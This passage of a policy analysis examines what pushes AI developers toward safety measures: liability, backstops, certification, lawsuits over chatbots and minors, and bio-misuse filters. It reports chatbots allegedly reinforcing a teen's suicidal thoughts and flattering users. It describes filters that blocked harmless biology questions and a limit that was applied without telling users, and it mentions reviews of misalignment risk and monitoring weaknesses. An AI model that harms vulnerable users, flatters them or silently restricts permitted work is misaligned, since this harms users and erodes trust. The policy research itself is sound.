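Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. They were losing money, and most of their value lay in ideas and employees, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Investors might have given them the money, or might have withdrawn.

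Both companies are now worth far more. The 2026 valuations in the table come from INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*.

| Developer | Valuation in Trout's analysis | $20 billion as a share | Mid-2026 valuation | $20 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | 33% | $965 billion | 2.1% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | 6.7% | $852 billion | 2.3% |

Anthropic could pay $20 billion from its cash, without relying on its valuation, which could collapse after a disaster. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it would have $111 billion left. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, it would earn back the $20 billion in less than three years.

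Anthropic has agreed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, much more than it has in cash. If a disaster drove away customers and investors, its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money remained. Even so, Anthropic no longer looks judgment-proof for a $20 billion loss. OpenAI probably isn't either, though its valuation is weaker evidence than cash in the bank.

If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of damage, all its cash would cover only 13 percent. Its shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which gives them another reason to be careful, but they would lose the same amount if the damage were $5 trillion.

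Trout concluded that limited wealth was not the main reason developers take too little care, and thought that leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Anthropic now holds more than six times that amount. It still warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But it fits Trout's view that competition discourages restraint more than a lack of money does. More cash raises s in the adoption condition, but it doesn't reduce D, the business a developer loses by moving more slowly than its rivals.

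### The case for a federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay part of the losses from an AI catastrophe too large for private insurers. The proposal follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which did this for nuclear power. A company's own insurance would pay first, then the whole industry, then the government.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million of private insurance, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions to cover losses above that. If the fund held $20 billion and a faulty model caused $60 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million, the AI industry would pay $20 billion, and taxpayers would pay the remaining $39.5 billion.

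CSIS wants the government to collect data on AI accidents before Congress puts the backstop into effect, because nobody can yet say how large it should be. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe and name an official to decide whether one had happened. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

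Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and each accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause damage at thousands of companies at once, with no single regulator to establish what happened.

CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard. A developer that expects the government to pay for losses above $20.5 billion has less reason to prevent them, even if no such loss ever happens. Having the government pay last preserves the incentive to avoid smaller catastrophes but does little to preserve the incentive to avoid the largest ones. Trout has proposed that the government charge developers for this kind of protection based on the risk they create. Developers would then save money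 by making their models safer, if the government could measure the risk better than insurers can now.

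## Certification in exchange for legal protection

A federal backstop could help careless AI developers as much as careful ones. Several other proposals would give developers legal protection only if they first passed an outside safety check. ElevenLabs could use its AIUC-1 certificate to win customers, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker is good at stopping strangers from misusing it. Protection from lawsuits would add to V in the adoption condition even when customers don't care about the restraint.

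### Ball's opt-in scheme

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a trade between governments and frontier developers:

1. A government authorizes private organizations to certify developers. It can authorize as many as it sees fit.
2. Each developer decides whether to join. One that stays out remains under existing law.
3. The certifier checks that the developer meets "a heightened standard of care".
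4. A certified developer gets protection from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when a customer's misuse of its model caused the harm.

If a criminal used a certified company's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the criminal, who probably couldn't pay, but it would have little or no claim against the developer. Ball would leave civil rights and consumer protection laws in force. The legal protection also doesn't seem to cover accidents that involve no customer misuse, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

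The certifier would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to certifying models one at a time because developers update them almost weekly. Ball's examples of useful safeguards include monitoring for illicit requests, resisting jailbreaks and giving the government models to test before release. They don't include slowing the training of stronger models, though the list is not meant to be complete.

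Ball wants private certifiers because a single government regulator would attract lobbying from AI companies and others. Lawyers, doctors and media companies whose income AI threatens could press it to make AI products less useful. Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often underfunds them. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which still uses outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support. Private certification has some of the same weaknesses, because a government office still has to choose the certifiers and notice when one is doing a bad job.

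### Regulatory markets

Ball credits the idea of competing regulators to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Clark co-founded Anthropic. In their design, the government sets the required outcomes and licenses several private regulators, and each company buys oversight from one of them. The regulators can compete on price and methods of checking, but each must show that it achieves the government's outcomes to keep its license.

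*Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, differs from Ball's version mainly in that companies can't opt out. It assumes a government powerful enough to make every AI company hire a regulator before deploying an advanced system. Developers would then pay for oversight even if it brought them no benefit, so the government wouldn't need to offer immunity. Ball's version is easier to pass into law because joining is voluntary, but it has to offer something that developers want.

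### When the trade pays

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that customers' misuse of a developer's model will cause $5 billion of harm. Certification requires safeguards that cost $25 million a year and cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the safeguards save society twice what they cost. The table shows how much the developer saves each year in expected damages, depending on the share of the loss that courts would make it pay (s in the adoption condition).

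| What the developer gets | Saving if it bears 40% of the loss | Saving if it bears 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards but no legal protection | $20 million | $5 million |
| Safeguards, and courts award half as much | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Safeguards and full immunity | $40 million | $10 million |

The developer that bears 40 percent of the loss refuses the safeguards if they come without legal protection but accepts them with either kind. The developer that bears 10 percent refuses all three offers, because even full immunity saves it only $10 million.

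For misuse, the lower figure seems more realistic. The developer's fault is hard to prove when a stranger did the damage, and many victims will never find out which model the stranger used. Ball argues against relying on tort liability to make developers pay for the harm they cause, but Ball's scheme needs that liability, because a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits won't give up much to avoid them. A legislature might therefore have to make developers easier to sue before they would join.

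Delaying a release could easily cost a firm more than the safeguards. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If a strict certifier held up a release and that cost Anthropic 1 percent of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $56 million, more than full immunity is worth in any row of the table. Certification is therefore more likely to lead firms to adopt misuse filters and better monitoring than to accept a long delay.

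### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a similar trade. Its March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This was broader than Ball's shield, which applies only to misuse by customers. The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations.

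By May the immunity had been reduced to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill still stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, the nonprofit that backed the bill, said a new version would change the type of legal protection. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, though he says the views in it are his own.

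The 2026 bill, which became law on September 9, dropped the presumption and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations." CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the final law, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organizations. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits. A developer could still advertise its certificate or show it to a jury as evidence of care, but neither use is likely to persuade a frontier developer to accept a demanding standard.

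Other states have been cautious too. Virginia's original bill would have created a framework for verifiers, according to Legilist's *HB 797* (2026), but the version Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 only directs a state commission to study one (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in May that includes a voluntary pilot program. In Ohio, a Fathom director urged legislators to pass HB 628, another voluntary scheme, and compared its certificate to a "green check", according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*.

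The most ambitious proposal is federal and closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than to Ball's. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* reports that the draft would require large developers to have an outside audit twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would license the verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the U.S. attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

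### Choosing the most lenient certifier

A developer that can pick its certifier is tempted to pick a lenient one, just like a shipowner who can switch classification societies. Hadfield and Clark respond that a lenient regulator will miss the government's targets and lose its license. This could work where results are frequent and easy to count. In banking, one of their examples, a government could set a target for how many consumers have access to credit and check it every year.

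Judging certifiers by their records works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient certifier and a strict one have three clients each. Each of the lenient certifier's clients has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the strict certifier cuts that chance to 0.5 percent for each of its own. After five years, the lenient certifier has an 86 percent chance of a spotless record, compared with 93 percent for the strict one. The government would probably see two perfect records and have no reason to revoke either license.

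The government could instead judge certifiers by whether they catch unsafe behavior. But *Both eyes open* warns against paying them only when they catch it. In its model, AI companies adjust their behavior to how hard regulators look, and regulators then have less reason to develop better tests. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from those that miss something they should have found. To know what certifiers had missed, the government would need to repeat some of the checks itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

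Ball leaves the oversight of certifiers to the government and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. One strong safeguard would be to take legal protection away from every client of a certifier that lost its authorization, which would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. Assigning certifiers at random would remove the temptation to pick a lenient one, but it would also remove most of the competition that Ball wants.

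### Immunity for a weak standard

A bad certification scheme could be worse than none. Suppose the developer that bears 40 percent of the loss can cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent with a cheaper safeguard that costs $10 million a year. It would adopt the safeguard without any scheme, because doing so saves $20 million a year in expected damages. Now suppose it can get full immunity by filing paperwork that costs $2 million. Immunity eliminates all $40 million of its expected damages, so it has no financial reason to keep the safeguard. Expected harm rises from $50 million a year back to $100 million, and the victims can no longer recover anything from the developer.

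Supporters of certification have offered several answers. Ball would require more care than the law already does. The original SB 813 made an exception for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The free-market Reason Foundation liked the bill's voluntary approach, but in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* it warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the standards should be and who should judge them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill in mid-2026 had a minimum level of standards, which meant obeying existing law, and an advanced level, which meant substantially exceeding it. If a legislature gives immunity, reserving it for the advanced level would at least stop developers from earning it just by obeying existing law.

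A rebuttable presumption is also safer than immunity. If the certifier approved a useless safeguard, a victim could still try to prove that the developer had been careless. But the developer would hold most of the evidence, so the victim would need a court order to get it.

### Too few auditors

Even a well-designed scheme needs people who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of those people probably work for the companies that make such models. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that a market for oversight would attract the necessary money and talent. Ball adds that private certifiers can avoid government pay scales and slow hiring, and that philanthropists would help fund them. But Ball concedes that the British and American governments staffed their AI safety institutes well.

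More money will probably bring in more auditors, but it may not make them independent. An engineer who leaves a developer to audit it has valuable knowledge, but may still have friends there, own shares in the company or hope to return. *Both eyes open* raises the possibility that existing firms will take most of the market instead. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. A firm like that can hire quickly, but it may also sell other services to AI companies and not want to lose that business.

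### What developers accept without immunity

Developers already give some outsiders access without getting immunity in return. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI also let METR test the company's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

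METR's work with Anthropic shows most clearly what a developer will accept. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 claim that the danger of models pursuing harmful goals of their own was low. They saw the internal version of the report but no other company data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

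On October 20, the reviewers published their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than someone who read only that version would conclude.

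Anthropic had announced much deeper access five days earlier, too late for that review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis.

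On November 5 METR published two assessments that drew on extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers can check much less of the second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

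These terms make outside review cheap for Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that it evaluated another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. Redaction also keeps trade secrets from rivals, so D in the adoption condition stays low, and Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model because METR dislikes it. The review makes Anthropic's safety report more credible and fulfills the promise of outside checks that Anthropic made in the White House Accord.

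*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Some of its money can be traced to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes.

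METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't made it lenient. METR (2026) had already found in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But an honest reviewer may still have no power to make a company change its models. The federal draft would let verifiers report a developer to law enforcement.

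Another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), aims to develop standards for audits, not to sell them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026. AVERI's paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could catch a developer trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review would probably not meet even the lowest level, because it relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written about itself.

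## Limits on chatbots for minors

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI characters, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both adopted limits for minors after parents who believed chatbots had harmed their children sued them and spoke to reporters. A lawsuit can make a company pay damages, which METR's public criticism of Anthropic can't do. The victims were the companies' own users, so this is product harm, and saved chats often record exactly what the chatbot told them.

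### Which came first

| Date | Lawsuits, inquiries and laws | Limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces limits on sexual chats the same day |
| December 2024 | Parents of two more children sue Character.AI | |
| April 2025 | Senators question makers of companion apps | |
| August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies, and more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI announces age prediction and releases parental controls |
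| October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law (October 13) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s (October 29) |
| November 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, Character.AI agrees to settle five cases, and Kentucky sues it | OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI, and Character.AI files for bankruptcy | |

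Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company announced its first changes on the day the family sued. It had presumably started work on them before then, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit, but the announcement came eight months after Setzer's death.

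Other families then accused Character.AI of giving their children sexual content or encouraging violence and self-harm. According to Dataconomy (2025), the company added a filtered set of characters, notices about time spent, and a tool that shows parents how their children use the app. In October 2025 it went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lower the limit until it ended such chat for them by November 25. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

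About a week after the Raines sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, the company promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of self-harm. It also predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the time of day they are active, and applies stricter content rules to anyone who seems to be a minor.

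At both companies, the first major limits came with or after the first lawsuit over a child's death. But the dates can't show how much of the change the lawsuits caused, because regulators and reporters were pressing the companies during the same months. Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it announced the ban.

### How voluntary the limits were

California's law came 16 days before Character.AI announced its ban on minors chatting. The law restricts what companion chatbots may produce and, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, requires companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI. The ban was voluntary, because the law did not require companies to stop minors from chatting and took effect only in January 2026.

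But the company had good reason to expect stricter laws. The day before its announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. A company that expects such a law gives up less by acting early, because it would soon lose those users anyway. The National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025) supported the senators' push for legislation and called voluntary action by technology companies "a Band-Aid".

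OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction were also voluntary. California's law protects users whom a company knows to be minors, but doesn't require companies to estimate every user's age. Some related measures became mandatory in January 2026, including reminding known minors to take breaks.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with states over harm to minors, according to The Information's *Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, reports that the deal included sweeping changes to how minors can use Instagram and Facebook. Unlike Character.AI, which could have dropped its ban at any time, Meta can't drop these limits when public attention moves on.

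### Why the lawsuits reached the design

Garcia's lawyers treated the app as a defective product. This mattered because Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were speech, which American law strongly protects. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

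In many states, a person who claims a product's design was defective must show that the company could reasonably have used a safer design. A missing age check is a good target for such a claim, because other companies already sell age checks. Character.AI's ban may also help people suing its competitors, since they can cite it as proof that a chatbot company can close open-ended chat to minors. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later fix to prove that its own earlier product was defective. Without this rule, a company might put off a fix for fear of helping the people suing it.

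Conway's decision was only preliminary, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Jones reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. The settlements compensated families but left other companies without a ruling on which safeguards the law requires.

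The ban did not end Character.AI's legal trouble either, because a restraint can't remove liability for earlier injuries. Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first such case by a state. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating it by October.

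### What the limits cost

Character.AI expected to lose users over the ban. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* quotes Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, as saying that "some users will churn", and puts the number of monthly users at more than 28 million. KQED, citing the company's legal filings, gives about 12 million in October 2026. The ban probably explains only part of this decline, since the company also introduced advertising and switched to cheaper models, and the two figures may count users differently. State attorneys general still cited more than 20 million in a notice they filed in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

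Dataconomy reports that the number of minors using Character.AI had already fallen noticeably after the company introduced earlier safeguards. The company therefore had less business to lose when it banned minors from open-ended chat.

The ban may have saved money, because Character.AI was losing money on its average user. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a sixth of both, the company would lose about $0.9 million in monthly revenue without them but save $1.7 million in computing. This estimate leaves out any adults who left because their younger friends did, and the value investors put on a growing audience.

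The other terms of the adoption condition also favored limits. Parents who sued could show a court their child's chats, so Character.AI bore a larger share of the loss than it would have if a stranger had misused its model. Age checks were affordable, and the company could combine its own model with tools from outside companies such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Character.AI could also keep selling subscriptions to adults.

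Character.AI also faced pressure from business partners and investors. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, Disney demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that the chatbots were sometimes sexually exploitative and were damaging Disney's reputation. KQED reports that potential investors worried about the lawsuits. App stores could also remove an app or change its age rating, which parents can see before a child downloads it. Reassuring these groups had value for the company even if it never lost a case (V in the adoption condition).

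Character.AI still filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that protecting minors ruins a chatbot company.

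The limits cost OpenAI much less relative to its size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and the parental controls left nearly all of them unaffected. The lawsuits also cover only part of the possible harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT didn't necessarily make them worse, but if it harmed even a small fraction of them, most of those harmed would probably never sue.

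### Whether the limits protect children

KQED reports that at least 2 million of Character.AI's monthly users were children, nearly a year after the ban on open-ended chats for minors. This doesn't prove that the ban failed, because minors could still use the app for stories and videos. But many of them could have gained access to open-ended chats by successfully lying about their age.

No age check is perfect, and a stricter one will wrongly restrict more adults. Suppose a chatbot has 2 million users under 18 and 10 million adults. If its age check catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults, 200,000 minors get through and 500,000 adults lose features or have to prove their age. Some of those adults will leave instead of uploading an identity document. The company therefore has a financial reason to choose a lenient check, even after accepting an age limit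 in principle.

Parental controls work only if a parent knows that the teenager uses ChatGPT and the teenager agrees to link the accounts. The teenagers who most want to hide their conversations are the least likely to agree, and they can open another account. Age prediction covers teenagers whose parents never set up the controls, but it may misclassify a 16-year-old as an adult.

Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced several more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight states that sued that month allege, among other things, that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around (Bernard and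 Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These are allegations, and new lawsuits can concern events from before the limits. A better test of the limits would compare serious incidents per million young users before and after each change, but the companies would have to share their records.

### What companies left alone

Anand told CNBC that he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". OpenAI didn't follow and still lets teenagers chat freely under stricter content rules. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that YouTube and Roblox also prefer milder limits on time or on what young users can see. A teenager who can't talk to a character on one app can usually find a chatbot on another, so the ban probably reduced harm on Character.AI more than it reduced harm overall.

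OpenAI had more to lose from a full ban. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and much else besides companionship, and they may become paying customers as adults. The company could reduce its legal risk with parental controls and content rules while keeping these users.

Meta tightened its chatbot rules for minors when publicity made the existing ones embarrassing. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them, at almost no cost to itself. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, it announced the broader step of suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters.

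The companies have been less willing to restrict features that keep people talking, and age limits leave those features in place for adults. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI object to its models' sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and their imitation of human emotion, which the states say increase use and make people dependent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT within days, after many users complained. But milder flattery may please users, so the company has less reason to remove it. Character.AI's chatbots also describe their own gestures and facial expressions, which is much of their appeal.

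Character.AI also kept training its models on conversations, according to a company disclosure that Jones cites. Kentucky alleges that the company trained its models on personal and emotional details that minors shared, and that it failed to get parents' consent for children under 13. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly collected data. Losing a model could cost a company far more than a fine, so this remedy would give companies a strong reason to handle children's data carefully from the start.

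### Whether a buyer keeps the promises

The states wanted any sale of Character.AI to settle child safety and age checks, but a draft contract contained none of their nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed on November 16 included statements by Character.AI about age checks and minors. However, those statements expire when the sale closes, and the buyer committed to no safety rules after that (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also called for a court order shielding the buyer from liability for past conversations.

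The price later rose from $10 million to more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer and that the buyer is committed to maintaining the company's safety standards. Excluding those accounts protects children already on the platform, but it doesn't stop a new 15-year-old from signing up as an adult.

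Disney is paying another $20 million for a license and other assets, so the two deals bring in about $52 million. That money must cover the company's debts and any remaining claims by families and states. If a court ordered Character.AI to pay $500 million, the sale could cover only about a tenth of that, even if nobody else had a claim. The buyer will be liable for harm it causes after the sale, which gives it some reason to keep the ban. The contract doesn't require it to keep the ban, though the court could add conditions at the hearing set for December 7 and 8.

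## Limits on biological and cyber misuse, and protection of model weights

Families could sue Character.AI because saved chats showed what its chatbots had told their children. A developer is much less likely to have to pay when someone uses its model to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network (s in the adoption condition is low). Even so, leading developers pay for filters against both kinds of misuse and to secure their model weights. They do much of this for commercial reasons, and since June 2026 they have also had to consider what the US government might do about a model it thinks is unsafe.

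### Filters against help with biological weapons

Anthropic's safety policy has several levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It requires the third, ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must also apply ASL-3 if it can't yet show that a model is well below that threshold. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic began preparing the protections before any of its models needed them.

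ASL-3 includes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and stop the model's answer if it seems to help with a weapon. Anthropic writes rules that separate forbidden requests from harmless ones, then trains the classifiers on examples of both.

Filters raise a company's computing costs and sometimes block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that its filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

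*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computation the filters need by checking exchanges in two stages. A simple calculation on the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a filter that needs more computation examines only the suspicious ones. This took about a fortieth of the computation of running one large filter on everything, and it refused only about one request in 2,000. These figures come from Anthropic's own researchers and apply to filters with a narrow target.

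Other developers have taken similar steps. OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies did the same that year because their tests couldn't rule out that a model would help novices make weapons. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it. In riskier cases the system pauses until a larger model has reviewed the conversation, so some legitimate users have to wait.

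OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for weaknesses in its safeguards. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $1.4 million, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A large developer therefore probably cares less about a filter's direct cost (C in the adoption condition) than about annoying its customers.

### Filtering a model instead of delaying it

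On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. At launch, these filters blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were obviously harmless.

Anthropic released Fable 5 before more precise biology filters were ready so that the model could come out sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for those filters would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Anthropic also made the filters less annoying by sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing them. It reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a filter of any kind.

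Suppose such filters cost $50 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $100 billion epidemic from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. They would save society an average of $100 million a year. If victims could recover only 5 percent of their losses from the developer, the filters would save the developer $5 million a year, far less than they cost. But if the filters also let the developer release a model one month sooner, and that model raised revenue by 5 percent, the extra month would bring in another $280 million at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.6 billion a month.

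This argument holds only if the developer wouldn't release the model without filters, which would be even cheaper. Anthropic had ruled that out in its safety policy. The filters made commercial sense for Anthropic because it had already committed to having them, and a developer without such a commitment would have had less reason to pay for them.

Once Fable was on sale, every false alarm gave a customer a reason to complain or leave. In August Anthropic released a new biology classifier that cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. It still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable for much of their work. Commercial pressure probably made the classifier more accurate, but that drop doesn't show whether it also misses dangerous requests more often.

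Users were also angry that Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized and made the limits visible.

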